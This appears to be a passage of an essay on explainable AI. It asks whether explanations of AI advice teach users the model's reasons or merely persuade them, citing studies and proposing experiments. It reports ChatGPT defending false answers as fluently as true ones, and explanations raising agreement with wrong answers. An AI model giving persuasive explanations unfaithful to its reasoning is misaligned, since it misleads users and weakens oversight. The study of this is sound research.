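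Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people responded to such explanations. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with yes-or-no or two-option answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to an AI called Theta. Depending on the question, participants also saw an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

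| What came with the answer | Agreement when the answer was right | Agreement when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones even when they saw only the answer, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

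Kim and colleagues produced these explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking why it was correct, so the explanations could not have conveyed the model's reasons for choosing an answer. ChatGPT defended true and false answers equally fluently, and participants rated the quality of the two kinds of explanation almost identically, at 5.5 out of 7. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 that also found people were persuaded by language models' explanations of wrong predictions.

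### Is it wrong to persuade people of the truth?

Someone might reply that a persuasive explanation helps the user when the model's advice is right, even if it teaches her nothing about the model. If the model correctly flags a patient who needs extra care, the patient benefits when the nurse accepts the flag, whatever convinced her.

The force of this reply depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of yes-or-no cases, and an explanation raises acceptance by a when the AI is right and by b when it is wrong. The user's accuracy then changes by:

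p × a − (1 − p) × b

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. On these figures, the explanation improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 29 per cent of the time. When the answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones, which raises the threshold to about 57 per cent. These are rough estimates, but many real systems would pass both thresholds. The estimates also weight all mistakes equally, whereas on a hospital ward, missing a patient who needs care may be much worse than arranging care for one who doesn't.

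So persuasion can improve decisions on average. But if an explanation's only purpose is to get people to agree with a more accurate AI, it would be simpler to let the AI decide. Bansal and colleagues looked back at earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that the AI alone would generally have done even better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent.

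The law or professional ethics may require a person to make the decision, as in much of medicine, but an explanation that is equally persuasive whether the model is right or wrong makes that person less likely to catch mistakes. Bansal and colleagues call it "deeply unsatisfactory and ethically fraught" if explanations merely soothe doctors into agreeing.

A better reply is that explanations should persuade more when the model is more likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tried this by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, using less certain language when confidence was low. Participants became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find the right answer once they doubted the model's. People with relevant knowledge, such as a nurse who knows her patients,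 might do better.

### Can the user check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, have argued that explanations help when they let the user verify the advice. They judge an explanation mainly by whether it makes the answer easier to confirm than to work out from scratch. If the readmission software displays "earlier admission: 3 March, ward 6", the nurse can look up the date and discover that the admission was another patient's, but she can't look up a bar labelled +1.5.

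The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this argument, because sources were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers. Contradictions had a similar effect. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. For example, the one about South America gave Brazil's population as 213 million, which is less than half of the 430 million it gave for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The inconsistent explanations accidentally gave readers a way to catch the error.

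But the option of checking only helps if people use it. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people click more often. In the logic puzzle study by Cabitza and colleagues, students also made mistakes on puzzles whose answers they could have checked.

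A user can also check and correct an answer without learning the model's reasons for it, for example by following a link to population figures. The argument therefore supports neither definition of explanation power. A source that exposes a wrong answer gives the user what they needed, but it counts as a weak explanation under the 2025 definition because it lowers acceptance, and under the 2023 definition if it conveys nothing about the model, which it may not.

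### Does the user need the model's reasons at all?

A more radical reply is that someone making a decision needs evidence about the case and can ignore the model's workings. A doctor wants to know whether the patient has the disease, so if an explanation points to a real irregularity in the heartbeat, it may not matter whether the model used that irregularity.

Herrewijnen and colleagues defend a version of this view for language models, suggesting that people treat the models' explanations as arguments to weigh. In medicine, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. This would avoid one danger of ordinary explanations, which present only the case for the answer the model has already given. Bansal and colleagues found some support for showing both sides. When the AI was unsure, people who saw highlighted evidence for both possible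 answers agreed with it less often than those who saw evidence for only one, but they were not significantly more accurate.

The reply works best when the user can judge the evidence and the evidence covers everything relevant. It fails in the bail study. Law students saw explanations that listed previous jail terms and missed court dates, which are sensible evidence about whether a defendant will return to court. They approved the model, but would have rejected it had they known it used race. Someone deciding whether to adopt a system, or whether it treated a person fairly, needs to know what the system used.

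Even for a single case, the model's reasons affect how much weight its advice deserves. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient is at low risk, but the software flags the patient as high risk. The flag gives the nurse new information if the software relied on an earlier hospital admission the nurse had forgotten, but not if it relied on an error in the record, even when the screen also shows accurate medical evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They want explanations to be useful as well as faithful. That is hard to reconcile with their advice not to treat the explanations as accounts of the model's reasoning, unless a separate method checks them.

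### A study that could tell the difference

A study has to report results separately for right and wrong advice to show whether an explanation conveys the model's reasons or merely persuades. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, show how much an average over both can hide. They gave 139 people images with their correct labels and an explanation of a model's prediction, but not the prediction itself. Participants had to judge whether the model was right, which it was in half of the cases.

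| Explanation | Correct judgements overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from GradCAM | 60% | 78% | 42% |
| Heatmap from SHAP | 56% | 34% | 78% |
| The model's confidence scores | 70% | 75% | 64% |

The two heatmaps had similar overall results, but GradCAM inclined people to believe the model and SHAP inclined them to doubt it. A study that used only correct predictions would have found GradCAM far superior. Only the confidence scores helped people recognise both correct and incorrect predictions.

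A study also needs a group that sees an explanation the researchers know to be false. This is a stricter control than an empty explanation because it gives users plausible causes that could persuade them. For the readmission software, the false version could name a trait that the model never uses, such as a recent fall. It should match the true one in length and layout, and other nurses should have rated it as equally plausible. Researchers could use records of past patients so that the false explanations affect nobody's care, and tell the nurses about them afterwards.

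The remaining requirement is a set of what-if questions about the model, which users should answer after they have made their decisions.

Here is how the results might look, using invented numbers:

| What nurses saw | Correct flags accepted | Mistaken flags accepted | What-if questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Flag and true explanation | 85% | 40% | 80% |
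| Flag and false explanation | 85% | 75% | 45% |

Both explanations raise acceptance of correct flags by 15 points, so they would look equally powerful in a study that measured only this. The other two columns show that the true explanation taught nurses how the model worked and helped them reject its mistakes, while the false one made them accept more flags, both correct and mistaken. If nurses with the true explanation had also accepted 75 per cent of mistaken flags, the conclusion would depend on their what-if scores. A score of 80 per cent would mean they had understood the model and been swayed anyway, while 50 per cent would mean the explanation had persuaded them without teaching them anything the test could detect.

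None of the studies discussed here combines explanations known to be correct or misleading, advice on individual predictions, and a test of what people understood about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani used explanations they knew to be misleading, but did not ask about individual predictions or test understanding. Bansal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues separated right advice from wrong, but did not test what people had learned about the model. In their heatmap experiment, Baer and colleagues controlled whether explanations were correct and tested understanding, but gave participants no advice to accept.

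Good systems make too few mistakes to study easily. If the software is right about 95 per cent of patients, a nurse who assesses 20 will see about one mistaken flag. Researchers can add more mistakes, but users who see many may become warier than they would be at work. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that people may have trusted their AI less because it was wrong half the time. Studies should therefore report the share of wrong advice and whether participants knew about it.

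Language models are harder to study because nobody has a full list of the reasons behind their answers. Researchers can partly solve this by planting a hint in the prompt and collecting cases where it changed the model's answer, so that they know at least one cause. They could then show some users an explanation that mentions the hint and others one that omits it. If both groups accepted the answer equally often, the second explanation would have been just as persuasive despite leaving out a known cause of the answer.
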